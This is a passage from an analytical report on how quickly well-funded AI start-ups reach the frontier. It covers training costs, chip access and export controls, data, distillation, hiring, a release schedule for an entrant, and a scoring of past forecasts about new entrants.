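The list of attempts is incomplete. TechNode (2025) names Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun alongside 01.AI, Moonshot and Z.ai as China's six leading AI start-ups. The first three probably meet the rule for inclusion, but their progress against the frontier is harder to date. Adding them would lower the simple shares from 18% to 15% and from 31% to 26% if none of them passed within 36 months. ByteDance, Nvidia and Huawei have also trained models above 10^25 FLOP, but they had already worked on AI for years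 and have no clear starting date.

Start-ups that failed before raising $100 million are also missing, as are unannounced attempts. Some companies raise that much only after a promising first model, so the funding requirement itself selects somewhat for success. Including the newest start-ups, which are still working on their first large models, would mostly add censored cases. Adding five, each censored at 20 months, would lower the 24-month survival estimate from 17% to 15%.

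Hindsight also affects which cases the table includes. DeepSeek is easy to count as an attempt to reach the frontier because it succeeded. A similar company that released three mediocre models and stopped mentioning AGI might not be in the table. Companies can also give up without announcing it, so the lack of exits in the table after December 2024 is only weak evidence that entrants have become more persistent.

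The attempts aren't independent, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty. Nine of the 19 began in 2023, when investors were unusually keen and new free models were appearing every few months. All five exits came within nine months of each other in 2024, and Microsoft's attempt began with one of them, Inflection's.

The moving frontier may be the biggest problem with applying these rates to the future. To count as a success, Anthropic had to match the best models of early 2023, while Moonshot had to match those of late 2025, which took far more money and compute to develop. The task didn't get harder in proportion, because later entrants could also learn from published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. Still, most of the omissions here probably make the success rate look too high, so a new entrant starting in 2027 would do better to assume that its chance of succeeding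 within two years is somewhat below one in six.

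## Compute, data and people as limits on entry

Computing power limits new entrants more than data or people do. An organisation that wants to release a frontier-scale model in 2027 will probably need more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware, and the largest data centres take one to four years to build. Entrants have found ways around shortages of data and experienced researchers. They can also save compute by copying the leaders' methods and training on answers from the leaders' models. An entrant with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't overtake them but may get within six months of them.

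### What a frontier training run costs

Published training costs usually leave out most of what a newcomer has to pay. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. It counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during each training run. By that method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A company like Google can use the same machines for other work afterwards, while a start-up has to find the full $800 million in advance or rent the hardware. Estimates based on public rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on lost value.

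Costs have also risen quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the leading runs became 2.4 times more expensive each year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year, which fits two other trends on the same page. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year:

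5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and that of a next-generation run at $1–10 billion.

If the cost of a leading training run grows between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, it rises between 5.8-fold and twelvefold in two years. A start-up that raises just enough for one of today's leading runs and takes two years to prepare will therefore have between a twelfth and a sixth of what a leading run costs by then.

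An entrant doesn't have to match the largest run, though. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 4 about twice that, and both probably fell short of the frontier in 2026. Grok 4, with about 5 × 10^26, was one month behind the trend line in 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable guess for an entrant in 2027, though an unusually efficient developer might manage with less. To finish that in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it would need

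10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 H100s

At $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $640 million. Cottier and colleagues found that chips make up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between them 17%. All the hardware would therefore cost about twice as much as the chips, or $1.3 billion. Newer chips would lower this somewhat, but the figure doesn't include the building or its power supply.

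### Why experiments cost more than the final run

Developers can't work out in advance exactly which data mix or design will give the best model, so they train many small models to compare the options, then larger ones to check that the gains last as the model grows. Some of these runs fail and developers have to repeat them. A developer commits its whole cluster to the final run only after this testing.

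Cottier and colleagues assumed, mainly from data on older models such as GPT-3 and OPT-175B, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over the whole project, more than twice the cost of the final run.

More recent company figures suggest that the final run takes an even smaller share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about 12% of the research compute of MiniMax, the Chinese start-up, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. The estimate doesn't count training MiniMax's video models as final runs. OpenAI's share was similar. These figures cover everything a company works on, including models it never releases, so they probably overstate what one model needs.

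They still show how far a budget based on the final run could fall short. If the final run occupies the whole cluster for three months and makes up 12% of the work, the same cluster would be busy for

3 ÷ 0.12 = 25 months

A newcomer can skip some experiments by using published methods, but MiniMax was also a follower and still used most of its research compute on experiments. Anthropic's spending suggests a similar pattern. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its about $9.7 billion in total 2025 expenses on training models. That $4.1 billion is more than eight times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

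### How long it takes to get the chips

xAI's Colossus is the best-known example of fast construction. Musk said that xAI had installed 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days "from start to finish", and xAI says that it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, quotes xAI as saying that others had told it to expect 24 months.

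The 122 days are hard to reconcile with the other dates. Colossus came online over the first weekend of September 2024, so the count must have started in early May, but Hetzner writes that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. Either xAI picked the site earlier than outsiders knew, or the 122 days include some preparation elsewhere. Unlike most newcomers, xAI also had an empty Electrolux factory to move into, so it didn't need to put up a new building, and it could draw on Tesla's chips.

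Larger sites take much longer. Epoch AI's trends page puts the typical building time for a gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for roughly a million US homes, at 2.1 years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, with xAI's projection for Colossus 2 at the fast end. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits, and counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. The time needed to find a site, raise money and order chips is extra.

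Colossus needed only about 150 megawatts, far less than these sites. xAI built it in four months, or about 38 megawatts a month, while building a gigawatt in 25 months works out at 40 megawatts a month. Construction time doesn't scale neatly with size, but the comparison suggests that xAI's record owed a lot to the site's small size.

A newcomer can avoid building a data center by renting, if somebody has enough chips in one place. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the leading developers rent too, and a start-up can't easily outbid them. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

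Electricity is a bigger obstacle to a national AI industry than to a single entrant. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation capacity, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A site like the first Colossus would need less than half a percent of Britain's capacity.

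### The chip shortage in China

Chinese entrants also face US restrictions on which chips they can buy. In July 2026, someone leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made to his investors. According to *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8% of that number.

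Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all its Chinese AI customers, so DeepSeek's order would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He was talking to investors, so he had a reason to blame chips for DeepSeek losing its place near the frontier. But Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for a model that probably fell short of frontier scale, so 16,000 would hardly have been enough for a frontier-scale run.

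Some companies seem to have gained access to American chips anyway. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled or accessed remotely in Thailand. According to Transformer, Moonshot almost certainly used Blackwell chips.

Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy nearly 80,000 H100s with their servers at the prices used above, though smugglers presumably charge more. That many chips would be more than enough for one frontier-scale run, but many buyers would have had to share them.

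### Text, specialist data and practice tasks

Entrants still have enough public data to train on. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, although much of it is poor quality. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens, about 9% of the low estimate, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Datasets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a dataset the size of Meituan's would reach 400 trillion tokens in under three years.

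Turning raw data into good training material is the slow part. Developers have to remove duplicates, filter out junk and harmful text, and decide how much of each kind of data to include. They can start this work before any large cluster is ready, so it doesn't have to delay the training run.

Private data is harder to obtain and it helps, but the evidence that newcomers need it is weak. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that private data favours big technology companies, which hold huge collections of searches, emails, documents and videos. They also expected companies to run short of professionally edited text as early as 2024. But DeepSeek and Moonshot entered without an email service or a search engine, and Bloomberg's financial archive didn't keep its model ahead of GPT-4.

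Practice tasks for reinforcement learning matter more than they used to. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that work. A developer might give it a broken program and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Each task must be realistic and have a reliable way to check the result, which is harder for legal advice than for mathematics or programming. Newcomers have to build or buy thousands of these tasks, and they also need compute for the model to practise on them.

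### Distillation

A newcomer can get some of its training data from a stronger model. In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. A competitor usually can't see those probabilities, so it trains on the teacher's written answers instead. People now call both methods distillation.

It works with surprisingly little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI gives the results, with R1's size counted in active parameters:

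| Model | Parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

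The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but lost almost a third of it on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. Anyone who judged the model only on mathematics would greatly overrate it.

Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the full model only 56% of the time. Epoch AI's overall guess of a several-fold saving seems reasonable, but it rests on very few cases.

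In its accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, but only 0.3% of the tokens in LongCat-2.0's pretraining. Distillation therefore can't replace pretraining, but that much data could noticeably improve the later stages of training.

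How much the three companies gained is unclear. Anthropic competes with them, so its account is not neutral. Some researchers look for copying by comparing the words that models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic used data from DeepSeek's models. Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation rather than from the company's own researchers.

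Distillation also has limits that a newcomer can't remove. A student model generally can't surpass its teacher by imitation alone, so it needs its own reinforcement learning to go further. Leading companies can restrict their best models to selected customers.

### Hiring experienced researchers

The teams behind large models have grown, though less than their lists of contributors have. OpenAI named 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, and Google named 941 for Gemini. Many contributors worked on the model only part of the time. Cottier and colleagues assume a typical share of 20%, which would make GPT-4's list equivalent to about 57 full-time people.

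Followers are still fairly small. Dolphin Research reports that MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees and Z.ai fewer than 1,000, with about three quarters of them in research and development.

Researchers' pay depends heavily on the country. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. MiniMax spends about 160,000 yuan a month on each research employee, or roughly $270,000 a year. Famous researchers cost far more, as Meta's hiring in 2025 showed.

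For the four models they studied in most detail, Cottier and colleagues found that staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of the cost. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, but a newcomer that has to buy the hardware would spend a much smaller share on staff. A team of 100 people at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a tenth of the $1.3 billion estimated above.

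A new entrant with enough money may still not find the right people. Vipra and Korinek argue that it has to fill at least some roles with people from the market leaders, because learning to build a frontier model takes years. Few people want to move to a company that is behind their current one, so the entrant has to pay them extra. Hiring them also gives it access to methods that the leaders no longer publish. They add that many more engineers can build models behind the frontier.

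The start-ups only partly support this, since the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai came from finance or universities. Vipra and Korinek's survey evidence is also weak here, because it covers ordinary companies that were looking for AI staff in 2021. Hiring from leading developers seems to help entrants save time and avoid mistakes, but it doesn't seem necessary.

The shortage of people has probably eased since 2023, at least for companies with money, because more people have trained a large model and more of the methods are public. Coding agents can also do some of an engineer's work, though the leaders benefit from those as well. Epoch AI's collection of data insights finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If agents come to do most of the research, the shortage of people will become a further shortage of compute, because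 agents need compute to run.

### Can better methods make up for ten times less compute?

Epoch AI concluded in an April 2026 essay that new ideas, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If a new method makes every laboratory twice as efficient, the one with ten times more compute is still ten times ahead. Only methods that give a bigger boost to the laboratory with less compute can close the gap.

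It is unclear whether new ideas help entrants with little compute catch up. A shortage of chips forces researchers to use chips carefully and may make them more willing to try unusual designs. But some of the best ideas, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, save more compute as models get larger, which favors laboratories that can train large models. Richer laboratories can also pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, came up with most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

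Copying helps both sides. Epoch AI cites one estimate of such spillovers in other industries, in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies with similar technology raises a firm's market value by 2–3%. Market value isn't a measure of compute, but the estimate hardly suggests a tenfold benefit. The academic copy of AlphaFold 2 scored about 80% on a standard accuracy test, compared with 90% for the original, but it used only about half the compute.

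Distillation favours poorer laboratories, but a several-fold saving is not enough to close a tenfold gap. The essay allows for surprises, such as another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### The close followers of summer 2026

Moonshot and Z.ai came very close to the leaders a few months after the essay appeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was just over three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. At first sight, this seems to count against the argument.

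More demanding tests show a wider gap. In July, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the program, out of 41 known flaws in a browser component | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
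| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't get these results from them. The safeguards may also partly explain the gap. If the public versions refuse to attack computers, a competitor can't learn much about how to do so from their answers. K3 was still better than earlier open-weight models, scoring 32% overall on the browser test compared with 24% for the previous best.

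K3 also isn't a clean test of a tenfold disadvantage, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute it took. If Kratsios is right about the Blackwell chips, Moonshot may have had more compute than people assumed.

The argument and the close followers are compatible in any case, because Epoch AI was asking who can compete at the very front, and an entrant may be six months late. If leading runs grow fivefold a year, the leading models of six months earlier took about 2.24 times less compute. Methods have improved too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell two- to sixfold a year, or 1.41- to 2.45-fold in half a year. Together, these give

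2.24 × 1.41 ≈ 3.2

2.24 × 2.45 ≈ 5.5

Being six months late therefore makes up for a compute gap of roughly 3 to 5.5 times. If the gap is tenfold, a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 remains, which distillation could plausibly cover. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that the follower knows the newer methods and that distillation saves compute on top of what those methods save. But it explains how companies with much less compute can keep arriving four or five months late without overtaking anyone.

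It also suggests how entry could become harder. If the gap grew to thirtyfold, entrants six months behind would still need distillation to make up a factor of 5 to 9, which is probably too much. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies are short of chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, whom the essay names as head of Z.ai, has said the difference between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

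### A schedule from funding to release

A start-up with enough money and a good first team could release a frontier-scale model in about two years if it does much of the work in parallel. This estimate combines the planning and training times in Erben and colleagues with the histories of the start-ups, and it assumes that the first large model won't be good enough.

| Step | Months after funding | Duration (months) |
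|---|---|---|
| Hire a core team | 0–4 | 4 |
| Rent a first, smaller cluster | 2–5 | 3 |
| Collect and clean data | 2–10 | 8 |
| Train small models and compare methods | 5–9 | 4 |
| Train and release a first large model | 9–13 | 4 |
| Order, install and test the main cluster | 4–16 | 12 |
| Pretrain the frontier-scale model | 16–20 | 4 |
| Post-train, test and release it | 20–23 | 3 |

These steps would take 42 months if done one after another. Overlapping them cuts that to 23 months, which happens to be how long xAI took from incorporation. Data work and small experiments can continue while builders prepare the main cluster, and the team can practise post-training on its first large model. The final run has to wait for the cluster, and most of the post-training has to wait for the final run. Hiring more people would not shorten either of them much.

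The wait for the main cluster usually determines the total time. If the start-up can rent one that is ready as soon as the first large model is finished, it needs 20 months. If it builds a gigawatt data centre, which typically takes 25 months, the total rises to 36 months, and it would be 54 at the slow end of Epoch AI's range for construction time. An organisation that already has a team and a large cluster could do the rest in about 15 months. DeepSeek, which had High-Flyer's chips and engineers, took 17. Mistral took 15 without such a start, so a new entrant can be faster than this schedule.

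This schedule is more likely to slip than to shorten. A failed run, or a third large model, adds about seven months. Investors may also want to see the first model before they pay for the main cluster, in which case work on the two would no longer overlap. The final run could also take longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. A nine-month run would move the release in this schedule to month 28.

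The start-up also has to choose the size of its cluster long before it knows what it will be competing with. In the schedule, it places the order in month 4, 19 months before the release. If the leading training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be almost 13 times larger at the release than when it placed the order. The start-up can put off part of the decision by renting, or by using a site with room for more chips, like the one in Memphis.

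## Forecasts of who would enter and when, checked against events

Forecasts about new entrants have more often been too early than too late. Of thirteen public forecasts that can be scored at least roughly, six were right, six predicted a model too soon or too many models, and one was too pessimistic about smaller companies. Very few forecasts are about entry time itself, and most are about related measures, such as how many very large models will exist or when one company will release its next model.

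### Counts of very large models

In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gave 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030.

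Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power used for AI. Past data suggested that it grows 6.3-fold a year, while another researcher's forecast had 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They also assumed that each year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and that smaller models would share it in roughly the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They then generated hypothetical models at random until the compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times.

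If the largest model takes half of the compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning leaned towards lower shares because they expected more developers to join. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers, although Inflection had given up on frontier models 13 months earlier.

Epoch AI first projected the compute used in the largest training run from what developers would spend on hardware, how much performance each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. Together, these projections had the largest run's compute growing 4.6-fold a year. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below the largest run's as it has been since 2010, and that the number of notable models would grow 18% a year. In a conservative scenario, spending on the biggest cluster levels off at $30 billion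 and 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, spending reaches $1 trillion and 528 models exceed that threshold.

Both groups tested their methods against past data. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but this proves little because they had fitted the model to data from those years. Their median of 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 was close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, though they had entered the size of that year's largest run by hand. Epoch AI's test was stricter because it held back the later data. Its forecasts of the 2024 counts were off by an average of five models when it used data up to 2022, and by eight or nine when it used data up to 2019.

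The next table compares the forecasts that have come due, or nearly have, with the models that have a usable compute estimate:

| Forecast | Median | Range | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI: above 10^25 by the end of 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 36 |
| GovAI: above 10^25 by the end of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | 38 |
| GovAI: above 10^26 by the end of 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26 by the start of 2026 | 10 | Not compared | 3 |
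| GovAI: above 10^26 by the end of 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | 3 |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | 30 | 10–80 (scenarios) | 3 |

The known totals are minimums. They include the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, three later models from 2025 (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) and two from 2026 (LongCat-2.0 and Mistral Large 4). The three above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 speculative. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's pretraining, as their similar training compute suggests, the two would count as one model under Epoch AI's rule.

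Most of these forecasts can't be scored properly because compute figures are missing. In Epoch AI's August 2026 table of models, the compute column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost every other closed model of the year. Epoch AI can't easily estimate the missing figures from benchmark scores, because reasoning models may not follow the usual relationship between compute and performance. The one clear result is that GovAI's range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 was wide enough, since the number of known models already exceeds its lower end.

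The forecast of ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 was probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of Grok-3's total, even though GPT-5 was released six months later. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. That month, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at a tenth of that size, as the largest known run.

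Developers seem to have moved compute away from pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were said to be getting too little from ever larger pretraining runs, and that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing in February 2025. But Transformer doesn't think the race to scale up pretraining is over. Undisclosed runs may also account for some of the shortfall.

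Rahman and colleagues came closer with a much simpler method. In 2024, they calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. The first model to pass that level was Grok-3, which xAI launched seven weeks into 2025.

None of these forecasts is about who will enter. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, so the number of models could double without a new developer joining the list. The counts also leave out efficient developers such as DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train even in April 2026.

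### Secrecy and small teams

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier correctly forecast, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less openly than they had over the previous three years. OpenAI had disclosed GPT-3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. The blank column in Epoch AI's table shows how common withholding such details has become.

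Cottier thought more secrecy would be good overall because he believed publication delays had slowed the spread of models like GPT-3. But followers have since become faster, and the best now trail by months, whereas Meta took two years to replicate GPT-3. One reason is that Meta and DeepSeek, which were not among the leaders in 2022, later released strong models with detailed accounts of how they built them.

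At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how three good engineers with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman replied that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training such models, but that people should try anyway. After an outcry in India, he explained that he had been answering a question about a team with $10 million. When he returned to India in February 2025, he said people had taken the remark out of context and that India should be one of the leaders in AI.

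The remark has held up as an answer to the question he was asked, since even DeepSeek and Mistral had far more than $10 million behind them. Many people took it as a warning that nobody new could compete, which would have been wrong within 13 months, when Mistral passed the capability test.

### Claims that only a few companies could stay

Kai-Fu Lee explained 01.AI's exit by saying that only large companies could afford to keep training frontier models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai soon proved him wrong.

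According to press reports of its fundraising documents, Anthropic told investors in 2023 that it expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of model development. Those rounds have barely begun, so it is too early to judge this prediction. So far, leads have become shorter. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has mostly passed between established American companies, so this is only indirect evidence about newcomers.

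Forecasts based on cost are harder to dismiss. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so only very well-funded organisations could pay for them. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat that projection, cite estimates of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, and put the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3–5 billion.

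The cost projection could come true without reducing the number of entrants, because available funding has grown too. A forecast of who will enter therefore needs to estimate both. Xiaomi plans to invest nearly $3 billion a year in AI, and Z.ai has been worth more than $100 billion on the stock market.

### Chinese laboratories and export controls

Forecasters were right to expect a Chinese model near the frontier. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 37 forecasters gave a combined probability of 81% on the question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* Metaculus had resolved it as "Yes" by December 2024, two years before the deadline. DeepSeek-V3 passed the six-month test that month. No Chinese model had led the ECI, so a question that required one to lead the field would still have been open.

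The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard within a year. It scored this as a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development board in July 2026. That scoring is generous, since the prediction gave LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples of major leaderboards, and K3 put Moonshot third among laboratories on the main Artificial Analysis index that month. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* sets a stricter test, which requires a Chinese model to reach first place on a major leaderboard and stay there long enough to change how the market sees China.

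Forecasts about export controls are mostly conditional, which makes them hard to test. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that the strongest systems of 2026 and 2027 would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. DeepSeek's later trouble finding enough Huawei chips fits his argument. Moonshot may have trained K3 on smuggled or remotely accessed Nvidia chips. If it did, the controls weren't well enforced, and its success doesn't test his prediction.

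### Promised release dates

On 22 July 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had begun training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. He promised "the world's most powerful AI" by "every metric by December this year", as quoted in *Grok*, Thompson's (2024) online record of xAI's models. xAI launched Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, 48 days after the end of December. If xAI had met Musk's date, its entry time would have been just under 22 months instead of 23.

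The delay probably began at the start of the project. The full cluster came online only in early September, about six weeks after Musk said training was under way, and six weeks is most of the final delay. He was also wrong about "every metric", since no xAI model had reached the frontier trend line on the ECI by early 2026.

Two other promised or rumoured dates have passed:

| Model | Promised or rumoured date | What happened | Slip |
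|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | December 2024 | Launched in February 2025 | 1.6 months |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | End of 2025 | Still unreleased in November 2026 | More than 10 months |
| First model from Safe Superintelligence | August 2026 | Nothing by October 2026 | More than 1 month |

Musk gave the Grok 5 date himself, in August 2025. The third forecast was only a rumour about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in June 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August 2026. FutureSearch at first treated this as important news, but by October it noted that the launch had never happened.

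The average delay is at least four months, but three cases are too few for a general rule, especially since two of them come from Musk. The average also leaves out models that developers never released, such as 01.AI's Yi-X-Large.

Governments have given few dates that can be checked yet. The nearest is the end of 2026, when Cosine's British model is due.

### Forecasting sites and play-money markets

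Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, became much more confident about newcomers in early 2025. On *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?*, the probability was 60% in January, 75% in February and 90% in April. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January very likely explains most of the rise. If so, traders had underrated DeepSeek until R1 made its abilities obvious.

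The question's rules make it less relevant to entry than its title suggests. A "new lab" is any organisation except OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and "Mixtral", presumably meaning Mistral. Alibaba would count, although it has trained large models for years. The new lab's model must also be at least a clear second in the world, or share first place, which is much harder than being within six months of the leader. The market runs until the end of 2027, so it can't be scored yet.

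A second Manifold question covered only whether Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, would train and release its own model in 2026. Traders put the chance at 80% in June, according to Manifold's list of questions for that year. The company did release one, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. But FutureSearch reports that Inkling ranked only thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so releasing a very large model wasn't enough to reach the frontier.

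Other questions are still open:

- Manifold's *A new entrant (not in top 100) on arena.ai enters top 50* (2026) gave a 63% chance that a company with no model in the Arena ranking's top 100 would reach the top 50 by the end of 2027. Only three people had traded on it, and a place in the top 50 is far below the frontier.
- FutureSearch's median dates for reaching the top five on the Artificial Analysis index are October 2031 for the start-up Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines.
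- Metaculus forecasters expect two new laboratories to become leading ones within two years of their founding before 2030.

The last of these comes closest to a forecast of entry time. It appears beside a question in which dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users how many frontier laboratories there would be at the end of 2025. That question has closed, but it isn't scored here because the answer depends so heavily on how "frontier laboratory" is defined.

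Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all passed the six-month test within two years of their founding. That is already more than the two that Metaculus forecasters expect, so the forecasters must be using a stricter standard or counting only later start-ups. If about one serious attempt in six succeeds within two years, two new successes would take about twelve attempts. Twelve well-funded start-ups could plausibly appear before 2030, but they would need to start by the end of 2027 to have the full two years.

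Polymarket, a real-money market, lets people bet every month on who will be first on a given day. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, asked which organisation would lead LMArena's text ranking on 14 November 2025. Its final crowd forecast gave Google 93% and any unlisted organisation 0%, and Google was first. A forecast made shortly before the deadline mostly reflects who is already leading, so this one isn't among the thirteen.

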